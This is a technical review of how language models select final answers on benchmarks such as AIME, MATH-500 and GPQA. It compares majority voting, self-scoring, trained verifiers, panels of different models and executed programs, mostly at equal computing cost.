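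Another reason for caution about the GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores is that they are suspiciously low. Qwen's developers report 62.9% on GPQA, nearly twice what the vote achieved here. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 75% for 30 models on a sample of 500 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 43.8% for Qwen's vote.

Liu's inspection of GPQA errors suggests that part of the cause is strict grading, which can count a good choice as a mistake. On each of six questions, four models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. In two cases the answer was correct but worded differently from the official one, and in a third the models had given the right quantity per mole instead of per gram. But even without these two sets, self-scoring's deficit is still 44 or 45 questions out of 2,553.

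### Why agreement among different models does better

Like the majority vote, the best selector in Liu's comparison relies on agreement between final answers, and no model judges a solution. DeepSeek-V3.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 each solve the question once, without seeing Qwen's solutions. A candidate's score is the number of these models that reached the same final answer. Ties go to the answer that is more frequent in Qwen's pool, and then to the earliest candidate.

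On AIME 2024 it found all 17 correct answers in the pool, while the vote found 11. Its score rose from 43.3% with 4 candidates to 50.0% with 8 and 56.7% with 12, while the vote stayed at 36.7%. A larger pool was more likely to include the answer that the other models had reached, but Qwen's most common answers hardly changed.

Liu's explanation is that different models make less similar errors. If Qwen tends to misread a question in a particular way, its 12 samples will repeat the misreading and the vote will select it. Three other models may also make mistakes, but if their wrong answers differ, two correct answers are enough to win. Liu measured how strongly errors coincide from question to question, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they fall on exactly the same questions. The average correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between different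 Qwen models and 0.47 between models from different developers. But on GSM8K, GPQA and AIME 2025, models from different developers had slightly more correlated errors than the Qwen models did.

Some of the gain must also come from the other models being better at the problems. On AIME 2024, a vote over 12 samples from DeepSeek-V3.2 gets 63.3%, compared with Qwen's 36.7%. To separate the two effects, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from each of the same models, which kept average accuracy equal. The mixed panels scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 and GPQA the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points.

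Even the AIME 2024 result reflects more than error correlation. Panels of only two models gained 13.3 points, but with blind tie-breaking they should do no better than the average of their members, however similar their errors are. Something else must have contributed, such as a tie rule that favoured the stronger model, or chance on 30 problems.

A user with several models may also do just as well by using only the best one. Kim formed all 4,060 possible groups of three from the 30 models and found that the group's vote beat its best member in only 10% of them. Ma and Zhang found that answers from another model can improve a weaker model's vote, but they did not show that this works better than using the more accurate model alone.

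Agreement among models fails completely when they all give the same wrong answer. Liu calls the rate at which this happens the shared-error floor. Suppose that each of M models answers a question correctly with probability p, and that a model which gets it wrong gives one particular popular wrong answer with probability s. Averaged over questions, the floor is

$$s^{M}\,\mathbb E\big[(1-p)^{M}\big]$$

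For four models, Liu measured a floor of zero on both AIME sets, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, though the doubtful grading probably inflates the last two figures. Wrong answers coincide more easily on multiple-choice questions because there are few options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

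*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. That could make the method less useful as models improve, but Liu saw no sign of this when stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were added to the panel. The AIME 2024 score was again 56.7%.

Because the panel brings in answers from models that know things Qwen doesn't, its success is no evidence about Qwen's own judgment.

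### Whether a model can judge its own answers

Liu also had four trained verifiers choose from Qwen's pool. On MATH-500, three of them scored between 92.8% and 94.6%, below the vote's 95.2%. Yet across all the candidates for this set, each verifier gave a correct solution a higher score than an incorrect one at least 74% of the time, though part of that figure reflects the difference between easy and hard questions. These verifiers were trained to judge mathematics, and most of them still lost to the vote. Such a loss is therefore weak evidence that a model can't judge solutions, including for Qwen, whose 93.2% falls in the same range.

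When a model scores solutions on a coarse scale, ties make it harder to select a correct solution than to judge each one. Suppose that five of 12 solutions are correct and the seven wrong ones all have different answers. The model gives a 10 to all five correct solutions and to five wrong ones, and lower scores to the other two. Picking at random among the ten tied solutions succeeds only half the time, while majority voting gets the question right because the correct answer has five votes and each wrong answer has one.

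Ties of this kind are common. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that whole-number scores tied in 27% of comparisons between attempts at programming and other computer tasks. Using the probabilities that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave to 20 possible scores, instead of only its top choice, raised its accuracy at separating successful and failed attempts from 73.1% to 77.5%. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found ties in 67% of comparisons between chatbot replies. When the judge compared two replies directly instead of scoring them separately, it achieved 61% of the possible gain over a random pick, up from 21%.

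Seeing other solutions can also reverse a model's verdict. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B rate one of its own wrong solutions to a contest problem 20 times. The solution assumed that three numbers were greater than 1, although the problem only required them to be positive. The model gave it a 10 on 19 occasions when rating it alone, but a 1 or a 2 on 17 occasions when rating it alongside three other solutions. The model could recognise the mistake, but would have missed it with a prompt like Liu's, which shows one solution at a time.

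Liu concedes that more elaborate prompts might narrow the gap, but argues that they cannot close it because the judge has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the solutions. Some evidence supports this argument. Buvanesh and colleagues found that repeated scoring removes random variation in the ratings but leaves many wrong solutions consistently ranked above correct ones. *When Does Verification Pay Off* found that self-verification helped the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, which include both of Liu's generators, less than the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The newer models may gain less because they already check their work while solving. Phrases that signal such checks appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1–2% of those from the older families.

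A model can still judge its own answers usefully when solver and judge share a blind spot. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat the majority vote when it checked each of its 200 answers many times. Qwen judged each solution in a single call, and probably a short one, since its majority vote scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, close to the 40.1% its developers report without long reasoning and far from the 85.7% they report with it. Liu did not test whether Qwen would judge its 12 candidates better if it reasoned at length or compared them with one another.

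## Voting and self-checking at equal computing cost

Longer reasoning may improve a model's judgments of its own answers, but it uses computing that could have generated more answers for the vote. A comparison at equal sample counts does not account for this, because it gives both methods the same N solutions and leaves out the computing that self-scoring uses for its checks.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, measure the full cost in units of one solution. If a model writes S solutions and checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost is

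$$C(S,V)=S(1+\lambda V)$$

A vote has no checks, so it uses only the compute needed to generate S solutions. If checks are as long as solutions, eight solutions with 32 checks each use as much compute as 264 solutions, so they should be compared with a vote over 264 samples. By this measure, Gemini 1.5 Pro's checks on 200 solutions to an AIME problem used enough compute to add more than 10,000 samples to the vote, although its vote had stopped improving long before that point.

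Comparing voting and self-checking at equal compute shows a user which method makes better use of a fixed budget. It doesn't show whether the model can judge its own answers, because self-checking may find correct answers that no number of votes would, yet use far more compute than the improvement justifies.

### Small models with the same number of tokens

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) tested three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 GSM8K questions and 150 MATH-500 problems. Mirzaei counted every token each method generated, including critiques and failed attempts, and compared the method's accuracy with that of a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. To estimate the vote's accuracy at each token count, Mirzaei had each model write 16 solutions per question, then repeatedly drew smaller sets from them and took a majority vote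 within each set.

For self-scoring, the model wrote eight solutions, read them all in one prompt and gave the number of the one it judged most likely to be correct. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its solution and rewrites it, here three times. In Reflexion, the model marks its answer as correct or incorrect. If it marks the answer incorrect, it writes down what may have gone wrong and tries again. Mirzaei also ran a forced version of Reflexion that always retries three times.

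The table shows each method's accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, the accuracy of voting with the same amount of compute. Mirzaei did not run the ordinary version of Reflexion on the 7B model.

| Model and question set | Self-scoring | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Forced Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3 (79.1) | 72.0 (78.3) | 74.0 (70.1) | 71.3 (76.3) |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7 (54.8) | 47.3 (53.6) | 46.0 (44.3) | 43.3 (52.3) |
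| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0 (88.9) | 83.3 (88.1) | 84.0 (85.4) | 83.3 (88.6) |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0 (66.1) | 58.7 (63.7) | 62.0 (63.5) | 60.7 (64.9) |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7 (93.2) | 88.7 (92.3) | – | 87.3 (92.9) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3 (73.7) | 66.7 (73.0) | – | 63.3 (73.5) |

On GSM8K, one solution took about 300 tokens, self-scoring about 2,300, Self-Refine 1,400 to 1,800, and forced Reflexion 1,200 to 2,000. On MATH-500, one solution took about 550 tokens, self-scoring about 4,300, Self-Refine 2,600 to 3,500, and forced Reflexion 2,800 to 3,300.

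Self-scoring, Self-Refine and forced Reflexion did worse than majority voting in all 18 comparisons. Ten of these differences were statistically significant after a correction for testing several methods on the same questions. Only two remained significant under a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons in the study.

Self-Refine's critiques did not improve accuracy over a single solution written with greedy decoding. Accuracy was identical in five of the six rows, and in the sixth Self-Refine solved four fewer problems. Majority voting with the same number of tokens raised accuracy by 2 to 9.5 points over one random sample.

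Reflexion's two small leads over the vote, both on the 1.5B model, come from runs in which it never retried. The model marked its first answer correct on all 300 questions, so the method produced only one solution per question and used little compute. More than half of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. The 3B model accepted its first answer less often, on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 problems.

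The extra computation self-scoring needs does not explain why it lost. The model replies with a single number, so self-scoring generates hardly more text than the eight solutions themselves. Counting only generated tokens even favours self-scoring slightly, because the model also has to read eight full solutions before it replies. When Mirzaei counted the tokens read as well as those written, self-scoring's deficit with the 3B model on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 points to 16.8.

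### Where the model's choice departs from the vote

Mirzaei also took a vote over the same eight solutions the model had chosen from. The next table compares the vote with the model's choice. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last three columns count questions out of 150. The single-sample figure comes from the separate pool of 16.

| Model and question set | Single sample | Model's choice | Vote | Different answers | Only the model right | Only the vote right |
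|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 | 30 | 2 | 14 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 | 17 | 3 | 11 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 | 55 | 2 | 19 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 | 48 | 1 | 27 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 | 24 | 2 | 4 |

On GSM8K the vote's lead shrinks with each increase in model size. On MATH-500 it grows from 11.3 points at 1.5B to 17.3 at 3B, then falls to 1.3 at 7B. At 7B the lead is no longer significant on either set. Mirzaei attributes the closing gap to the model choosing the same answer as the vote more often, rather than to better judgment in the largest model. On this reading of the last two columns, the model's departures from the vote remain mostly mistakes. When exactly one of the two was right, it was the model in 12.5%, 21.4% and 20.0% of cases on GSM8K at 1.5B,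 3B and 7B, and in 9.5%, 3.6% and 33.3% on MATH-500. The model would have to be right in more than half of these cases to overtake the vote.

The evidence is strong for the two smaller models, which were right in only 8 of 79 such cases. The 7B model had only 11 such cases and got three right. A judge exactly as good as the vote would do that badly about one time in nine, so these counts do not rule out that the 7B model was as good as the vote.

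The growing agreement could also arise without the model judging the solutions. A single sample from the 7B model is right on 90% of GSM8K questions, so many pools must be nearly unanimous, and even a random pick would usually match the vote. The model could also see all eight solutions at once, so it may choose the majority answer because that answer appears most often in the prompt, which is information the vote already uses.

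The model's choice scored between 3.7 points worse and 3.4 points better than a single random sample. For the 1.5B model, this is partly because it picked the first solution on the list about three-quarters of the time. The first of eight random samples is no more likely to be correct than any other, so a model that usually picks it scores about the same as one that picks at random.

Mirzaei's threshold of one half measures whether overriding the vote helps. A random pick would score well below it, and scores only 18% in the worked example with 100 questions. To tell whether the 7B model's 20% and 33% reflect any judgment, one would need the same figure for random picks from that model's own pools.

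The 7B result also depends on how one treats unfinished solutions. Mirzaei capped each output at 1,024 tokens, which cut off some long MATH-500 solutions before the answer. On the 109 problems where every method and every sample gave a readable answer, the 7B model's choice beat the equal-compute vote by a significant 2.7 points. These are mostly the shorter and easier problems, so neither the result on this subset nor the result on all problems is clearly the right one.

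### Long checks against more votes

A model that must reply with a number immediately has little chance to find errors. Singhi and colleagues tested an alternative that takes more computation, in which the model writes a step-by-step check and ends with a yes or no. They averaged the probability of "Yes" over all checks of each solution and returned the solution with the highest average.

In their main experiment, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems, and a copy fine-tuned as a verifier checked each solution up to 32 times. The verifier was trained on checks written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had the correct solutions in its prompt. With the same number of solutions, the verifier with 32 checks was more accurate than majority voting, and it matched voting's accuracy with a quarter as many solutions. At equal compute, majority voting was more accurate.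 The verifier needed 8 times as much compute to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%.

The fine-tuned model's checks could be twice as long as solutions, so generating one solution and checking it 32 times could take as much compute as generating 65 solutions. A full run of 256 solutions, each checked 32 times, would then take as much compute as generating 16,640 solutions, or 130 times the compute for the 128 solutions at which the vote stopped improving.

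That gain is weak evidence about Llama's own judgment, because without fine-tuning the same 8B model needed up to 16 times as much compute to reach the fine-tuned copy's accuracy. Singhi and colleagues also had two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and QwQ-32B, check their own solutions without training them as judges. QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, works through a problem at length before it answers.

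| Model judging its own solutions | Question set | Compute to match the vote | Compute for the largest reported gain | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH (128 problems) | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA Diamond (64) | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 (30) | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The vote had levelled off in all three cases, so these gains, if real, must come from the verdicts rather than from more samples. The gains are also tiny, since 1.7% of 128 problems is about two problems and 2.5% of 30 is less than one. A gain of less than one problem is possible only because the researchers averaged over many draws from a larger set of solutions. A different selection of problems could easily erase these gains. With other prompts, Llama 3.3 70B's self-scoring at best roughly matched the vote on similar questions, which also suggests that any advantage is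 small.

Most of the good results needed at least 32 checks per solution, because single checks were noisy. When self-checking with Qwen3-235B did worse than majority voting, it used only one check per solution.

### Why more checks do not always help

Self-scoring uses computation both to write solutions and to check them. For Llama 3.3 70B without training as a checker, Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.69}$ and the best number of checks per solution as $C^{0.43}$, where $C$ is the computing budget. With ten times the budget, the best allocation has about five times as many solutions and 2.7 times as many checks per solution.

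No such rule seems to work well in every setting. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) tested several fixed rules, including an adaptation of this one, on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. Each rule had at least one setting where it scored at least 2.5 points below the best way of dividing the budget.

One reason is that repeated checks remove only random mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Iyengar works out when repetition makes selection worse. Let $T_k$ be the chance that most of k checks accept a correct solution, $F_k$ the chance that most accept a wrong one, and p the share of solutions that are correct. If the program picks at random among the accepted solutions, then with a large pool its accuracy approaches

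$$\frac{pT_k}{pT_k+(1-p)F_k}$$

Using k checks instead of one lowers this limit exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1}>\frac{T_k}{T_1}$$

Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and each check accepts a correct one 80% of the time. Half of the wrong solutions look convincing and pass a check 70% of the time, while the others never pass. With one check, the share of correct solutions accepted (T) is 0.8 and the share of wrong ones accepted (F) is 0.35, so 70% of the accepted solutions are correct. With very many checks decided by majority, all the correct solutions and all the convincing wrong ones are accepted. T rises to 1 and F to 0.5, which lowers the accuracy to 67%.

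A program that ranks solutions by their average score, as Singhi and colleagues' program did, would avoid this loss, since 80% is higher than 70%. It would fail if convincing wrong solutions passed more often than correct ones. The judges in Iyengar's data met the condition for harm on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

### Reasoning models

When a model reasons at length, checking its solutions can take more computation than writing them. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured this for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and a verifier trained from the same model. A single check of each of 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took over 50% more computation than writing the solutions.

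Extra votes also improve accuracy less for these models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same models with and without a written chain of reasoning. Going from one sample to eight raised accuracy three times as much without reasoning as with it. But the models had only a third as much room to improve when they reasoned, and voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap in both modes. The smaller gain makes voting easier for self-scoring to beat at a given computing budget, although self-scoring also has fewer mistakes left to correct.

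In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) ran an equal-compute test with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on 100 GPQA questions. Their system can decline to answer. Qwen solves each question, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rewrites the solution as separate steps, and Qwen judges each step. This generates about 45,000 tokens per question, roughly the compute needed for eight solutions. The system approved an answer in 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the approved answers were right.

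A rule based only on agreement did nearly as well. It answered only when all eight of Qwen's samples gave the same option, which also happened on 35% of questions, and 82.9% of those answers were right. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 8.2 points in the vote's favour to 18.5 points in the system's, so 100 questions were too few to establish a difference between the two methods.

In the main setup, a second model rewrites the solutions, so it is not pure self-judgment. When Qwen did every job itself, it approved 30.5% of attempts and was right on 75.4% of them, which is below the result for eight agreeing samples. Much of the problem comes from the rewriting. In a diagnostic run with Qwen in every role, 67 of the 88 questions the system finished never reached a judge.

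### Information that extra votes do not supply

Scores can improve a majority vote even when choosing the highest-scoring solution is less accurate than voting. Montgomery and colleagues trained a small model to score solutions to AIME 2025 problems. With 32 samples per problem, the highest-scoring solution was right 60.8% of the time, while a majority vote was right 66.6% of the time. Adding up the scores of the solutions that reached each answer and choosing the answer with the highest total, so that both frequency and score counted, was right 68.8% of the time. Scoring added only 2% to the computation. The scorer was a trained verifier, so this result is not evidence that a model can judge its own solutions.

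Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, looked for such information in untrained models. They had five small open models answer MMLU-Pro questions and stopped each vote after 12 of 16 planned answers, which gave 2,000 unfinished votes. In 268 of these, the correct answer had appeared but was too far behind to win even with all four remaining votes, so only a different selection method could have chosen it.

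Each model then judged its own candidate answers. It saw each distinct answer once, with one line of reasoning and no vote counts, so it could not copy the majority. The models picked the correct answer in 34% of the 268 cases, compared with 15% when they solved the same questions directly.

The comparison with direct solving probably overstates the smaller models' judgment, because the list they chose from always included a correct answer and was usually shorter than the full set of up to ten options. A random pick from three candidates would be right a third of the time. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, found the correct answer in 76% of cases, but it could solve 70% of those questions directly, so most of its success came from knowing the subject.

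Where the vote was already right, judging by the small models also replaced the correct answer in 29% of cases. Over all 2,000 unfinished votes, judging scored 0.05 points higher than casting the four remaining votes, with a 95% interval from −2.35 to +2.50. Li and Li did not match the amount of computing used by the two options.

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026) also reports that the result depends on how good the vote already is. When choosing from fixed pools of eight candidates, judges beat the vote by 6.0 points if fewer than one in eight candidates tended to be correct, but lost to it by 3.2 points if more than five in eight were.

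A user would therefore gain most by running self-checks only where the vote is likely to be wrong. Li and Li identified those cases with the answer key, which a user does not have.

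## Overriding the majority answer in contest mathematics

A user without the answer key can look for signs that the majority answer is wrong, such as further answers to the same question that agree on a different result. Ma and Zhang tested overriding the majority answer when this sign appeared, using 150 problems, 30 from each of five mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. They used three open reasoning models: an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek (R1-8B), OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B.

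Each model wrote 16 solutions per problem, and the most frequent answer won the vote. Ma and Zhang then collected eight more answers and overrode the vote only if at least k of the eight agreed on a different answer, with k set to 5, 6, 7 or 8. The additional answers came from new solutions by the same model, programs the model had written, or solutions by a different model, called the helper. A model judged its own earlier answers only in a separate test in the appendix.

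### When the pool has no correct answer

Averaged over the three models, the vote was right in 78.4% of cases and coverage was 87.7%, so even a perfect selector could gain only 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, at least one of the 16 solutions reached the correct answer only 43% of the time. The 95% interval for that share is wide, from 32% to 56%, because the wrong votes fall on just 57 distinct problems.

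The share of wrong votes that selection could correct depends heavily on the questions. In *ARBITER*, Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026) drew 24 solutions per question from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B and Microsoft's Phi-4. When the vote was wrong on GSM8K's grade-school problems, the correct answer was among the five most frequent ones in 68% or 69% of cases for every model. On MATH-500, the figure was only 30% or 31%. On harder mathematics, then, methods that only select among existing answers cannot correct most of the vote's errors. Generating a new solution or running a program can still produce an answer that the pool lacks, but it can also introduce a new mistake.

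### More solutions from the same model or a better one

The table shows how much the overrides changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Source of the eight further answers | k = 5 | k = 6 | k = 7 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new solutions | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, programs run on a computer | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| More accurate helper | +8.59 | +5.03 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
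| Less accurate helper | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

New solutions by the same model overrode 1.0% of majority votes at k = 5, 0.1% at k = 6 and none at the stricter settings. The model is never shown the majority answer, so these solutions are further votes rather than judgments of that answer.

Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct one 30% of the time. A vote over 16 solutions will usually pick the wrong answer. If the model then generates eight more solutions, at least five will be correct about 6% of the time, and at least six about 1% of the time. Ma and Zhang's results are similar. When the vote was wrong, new solutions overrode it in 4.5% of cases when five had to agree (k = 5) and in 0.7% when six had to agree (k = 6). At k = 5, no answer got five votes in 60% of these cases, and at least five solutions repeated the majority's mistake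 in another 31%.

A helper's solutions are also votes, but they come from a model with different strengths. More accurate helpers made 9.0 rescues and about 0.5 regressions per 100 cases at k = 5. The gain came mostly from the helper being better at the problems, since R1-8B's vote was right on 69.6% of them and Qwen3-30B's on 84.2%. Letting Qwen3-30B override R1-8B's vote raised accuracy by 14 points, but the result was still 0.4 points below a simple vote over the same eight Qwen3-30B solutions. The best combination, gpt-oss-20b with Qwen3-30B as its helper, scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +4.4.

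Requiring more agreement did not reliably make overrides safer. For more accurate helpers, 84% of overrides were rescues at k = 7 but 54% at k = 8. The unanimous overrides came from only five problems, so this drop may be due to chance.

### Programs as outside evidence

Programs helped more than new solutions did, although the same model wrote both. Ma and Zhang asked the model for a complete Python program that computes the answer, for example by searching all possibilities, and prohibited programs that only print a number the model has already worked out. The model could not run code itself. Ma and Zhang ran each program for up to 60 seconds and counted its output as one of the eight answers.

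At k = 5 the programs made 2.8 rescues and 0.7 regressions per 100 cases, and at k = 6 they made 2.6 rescues and no regressions. About a third of the overrides at k = 6 replaced one wrong answer with another.

The programs were also less likely than new solutions to repeat a wrong majority answer. At least five of the eight programs returned it in 11% of cases, compared with 31% for new solutions. The difference is partly because fewer than five programs gave a usable output in 29% of these cases. Among cases with at least five usable outputs, the figures are 15% for programs and 32% for new solutions.

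A problem from the February 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) shows how a program can avoid an error in reasoning. It asks for the number of ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations and reflections counted separately. The 7 can only go between 1 and 2. The 6 cannot be next to 4, 5 or 7, so it must have 3 on one side and either 1 or 2 on the other. The 4 and 5 fill the last two places in either order. With seven places for the 7, two ways to put 1 and 2 beside it, two places for the 6 and two orders for 4 and 5, the total is

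$$7\times2\times2\times2=56$$

*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that overlooked the arrangements with 6 next to 1 and answered 28. Two other correction methods did not change that answer. A program found 56 by testing each arrangement against the rule instead of relying on the faulty argument.

Ma and Zhang also tested whether the benefit came from running the programs or just from writing them. In an earlier experiment with gpt-oss-20b, they either ran a set of programs or had the model predict what the same programs would print. Running them produced 15 overrides and raised accuracy by 3.3 points (95% interval 0.8 to 6.5), while predicting their output produced no overrides. The gain therefore depended on evidence that the model could not produce by itself, and it does not show that the model recognises better answers.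 However, the 15 overrides involved only five distinct problems.

The main result for programs also rests on few cases, since unanimous overrides occurred on just eight distinct problems. Ma and Zhang chose 30 problems per contest after they had results for all 183 eligible ones, but the gain at k = 6 is almost the same on the full set, at 2.61 points. A bigger limitation is that these are all contest problems, and a short program can solve many of them by brute force. Programs may help much less in other subjects.

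### The model's verdicts on its leading answers

The appendix test that comes closest to measuring self-judgment used an earlier protocol and a different set of problems. The model wrote 16 solutions, or 64 if fewer than 80% of the first 16 agreed. Ma and Zhang tried to correct the vote only when agreement stayed below 80%, by having the model judge each of its five most frequent answers four times.

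Under a loose rule, an answer replaced the majority answer if it was the only one to receive any positive verdicts. This happened for 12 pools, and in six of them the new answer had received only one positive verdict. A strict rule required all four verdicts on the majority answer to be negative and all four on one alternative to be positive. It raised accuracy by 0.1 points on both the development and test problems.

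The gain may be this small because the model judges poorly or because the strict rule almost never applies. If each verdict were independently right 80% of the time, all eight verdicts needed for a rescue would be right only 17% of the time. But repeated verdicts on one answer are not independent. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that, for gpt-oss-20b and a smaller Qwen model, consistent misjudgments make up 91% to 99% of the ranking errors that remain after many rounds of scoring.

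R1-8B did better in a small test on GPQA's science questions. It solved each question again after seeing its earlier candidate answers, rather than only judging them, and an override required all the new solutions to agree on one alternative. Of the 353 pools that qualified for correction, 13 were overridden, and all 13 overrides were rescues. Some of the 13 may concern the same question, because each question had up to four pools.

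*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) gives stronger evidence that verdicts can beat the vote in contest mathematics. Guan and Du entered eight solutions into a knockout tournament and had the model compare each pair five times, each time on a different aspect, such as logical soundness. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged its own solutions, the tournament winner was right on 97 of 150 AIME problems, against 80 for the vote, and on 33 of 93 HMMT problems, against 24. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tournament beat the vote by only three problems on the AIME and one on the HMMT.

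Comparing solutions seems to matter. When Gemini instead approved or rejected solutions one at a time on the same aspects, it got five fewer problems right than the vote on each contest. GPT-5-mini still beat the vote that way, but by only six and three problems. In Guan and Du's example of the HMMT problem about the circle of seven numbers, one solution left out rotations and answered 8, another correctly answered 56, and four of the five comparisons favoured 56. For eight solutions, the tournament needs 70 judging calls (seven matches, each with five comparisons in both orders), while the vote needs none.

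### Verdicts in close votes

If a verdict counts as one vote among several, it can change the outcome only when the vote is close. Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, measured what happens in those cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered 190 of the harder MATH-500 problems seven times in each of three runs. Shu used the answer key to mark every answer right or wrong, then replaced one of the seven marks in each vote with a verifier's. A majority of right marks counted as a correct decision, so the replacement could matter only when three or four of the seven answers were right, as they were in 59 of the 570 votes.

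Let S be the number of right marks among the original seven, and let V equal 1 if the verifier's mark is right and 0 otherwise. Averaged over which mark the verifier replaces, the accuracy change on close votes is

$$\frac47\Big[P(S{=}3)\,P(V{=}1\mid S{=}3)-P(S{=}4)\,P(V{=}0\mid S{=}4)\Big]$$

The probabilities of S refer only to close votes. When S is 3, the verifier produces a rescue only if it is right and replaces one of the four wrong marks. When S is 4, the verifier causes a regression only if it is wrong and replaces one of the four right marks.

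With the more accurate DeepSeek-V4-Flash as verifier, accuracy on close votes rose by 24.2 points, or 2.5 points over all 570 votes. When the two models swapped roles, accuracy on DeepSeek's close votes fell by 11.2 points. In effect, the verifier solves the problem and its answer is checked against the key, although Shu calls the verifier's marks verdicts. The results are therefore stronger evidence about which model is the better solver than about which is the better judge.

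The harm also depends on using the key. When Shu counted the answers themselves, as an ordinary vote does, the loss with swapped roles shrank to 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. A weak model's wrong answer usually matches no other answer, so it rarely gives a wrong answer enough votes to win.

Shu also tried five ways to get a more useful vote from the model that wrote the answers, including a prompt to act as a meticulous verifier. None gave a reliable gain. An extra answer from GPT-4o-mini was right 65% of the time overall but only 44% on close votes. Shu defined a close vote as one where the model got three or four of its seven answers right, so one more answer should be right about half the time, which explains much of the drop.

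Letting a judge overturn close votes outright can also lower accuracy. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o read debates among three other models that had ended in a two-to-one split, and could overturn the majority. It did so correctly 70 times and wrongly 94 times, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The minority was right in only 26% of all the splits, so GPT-4o's 43% success rate was better than overturning splits at random, but below the 50% needed to break even.

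### Adding evidence to the vote

Cai and colleagues also found that direct judging did harm. Qwen3-4B compared summaries of its rival answers on 217 GSM8K questions where it had given at least two different answers more than once each. Its judgments corrected one wrong majority answer but replaced six correct ones with wrong answers. A similar method without a safeguard based on vote counts corrected seven answers but turned 29 correct answers into wrong ones.

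Their own method keeps the vote and adds evidence to it. The model solves each question about 24 more times, first stating what the question asks for. It then solves it about four more times with an interpretation taken from one of the two leading answers as a hypothesis to check. The score for the runner-up against the majority answer is

$$\Delta=\log\frac{b_2+1}{b_1+1}+r_f\log\frac{f_2+1}{f_1+1}+r_g\log\frac{g_2+1}{g_1+1}$$

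Here b counts votes in the original pool, f counts solutions that began by restating the question, and g counts solutions that checked a hypothesis. Subscript 1 marks the majority answer and subscript 2 marks the runner-up. The weights $r_f$ and $r_g$ are the shares of the new solutions that reached either of these answers. The runner-up wins if Δ is positive.

In one example, the majority answer was wrong and led the runner-up by 18 votes to 4. The restated solutions favoured the runner-up by 13 to 8, and the hypothesis checks did so by 4 to 0. With both weights set to 1, the score is −1.34 + 0.44 + 1.61 = 0.72, so the method overrides the vote and selects the runner-up.

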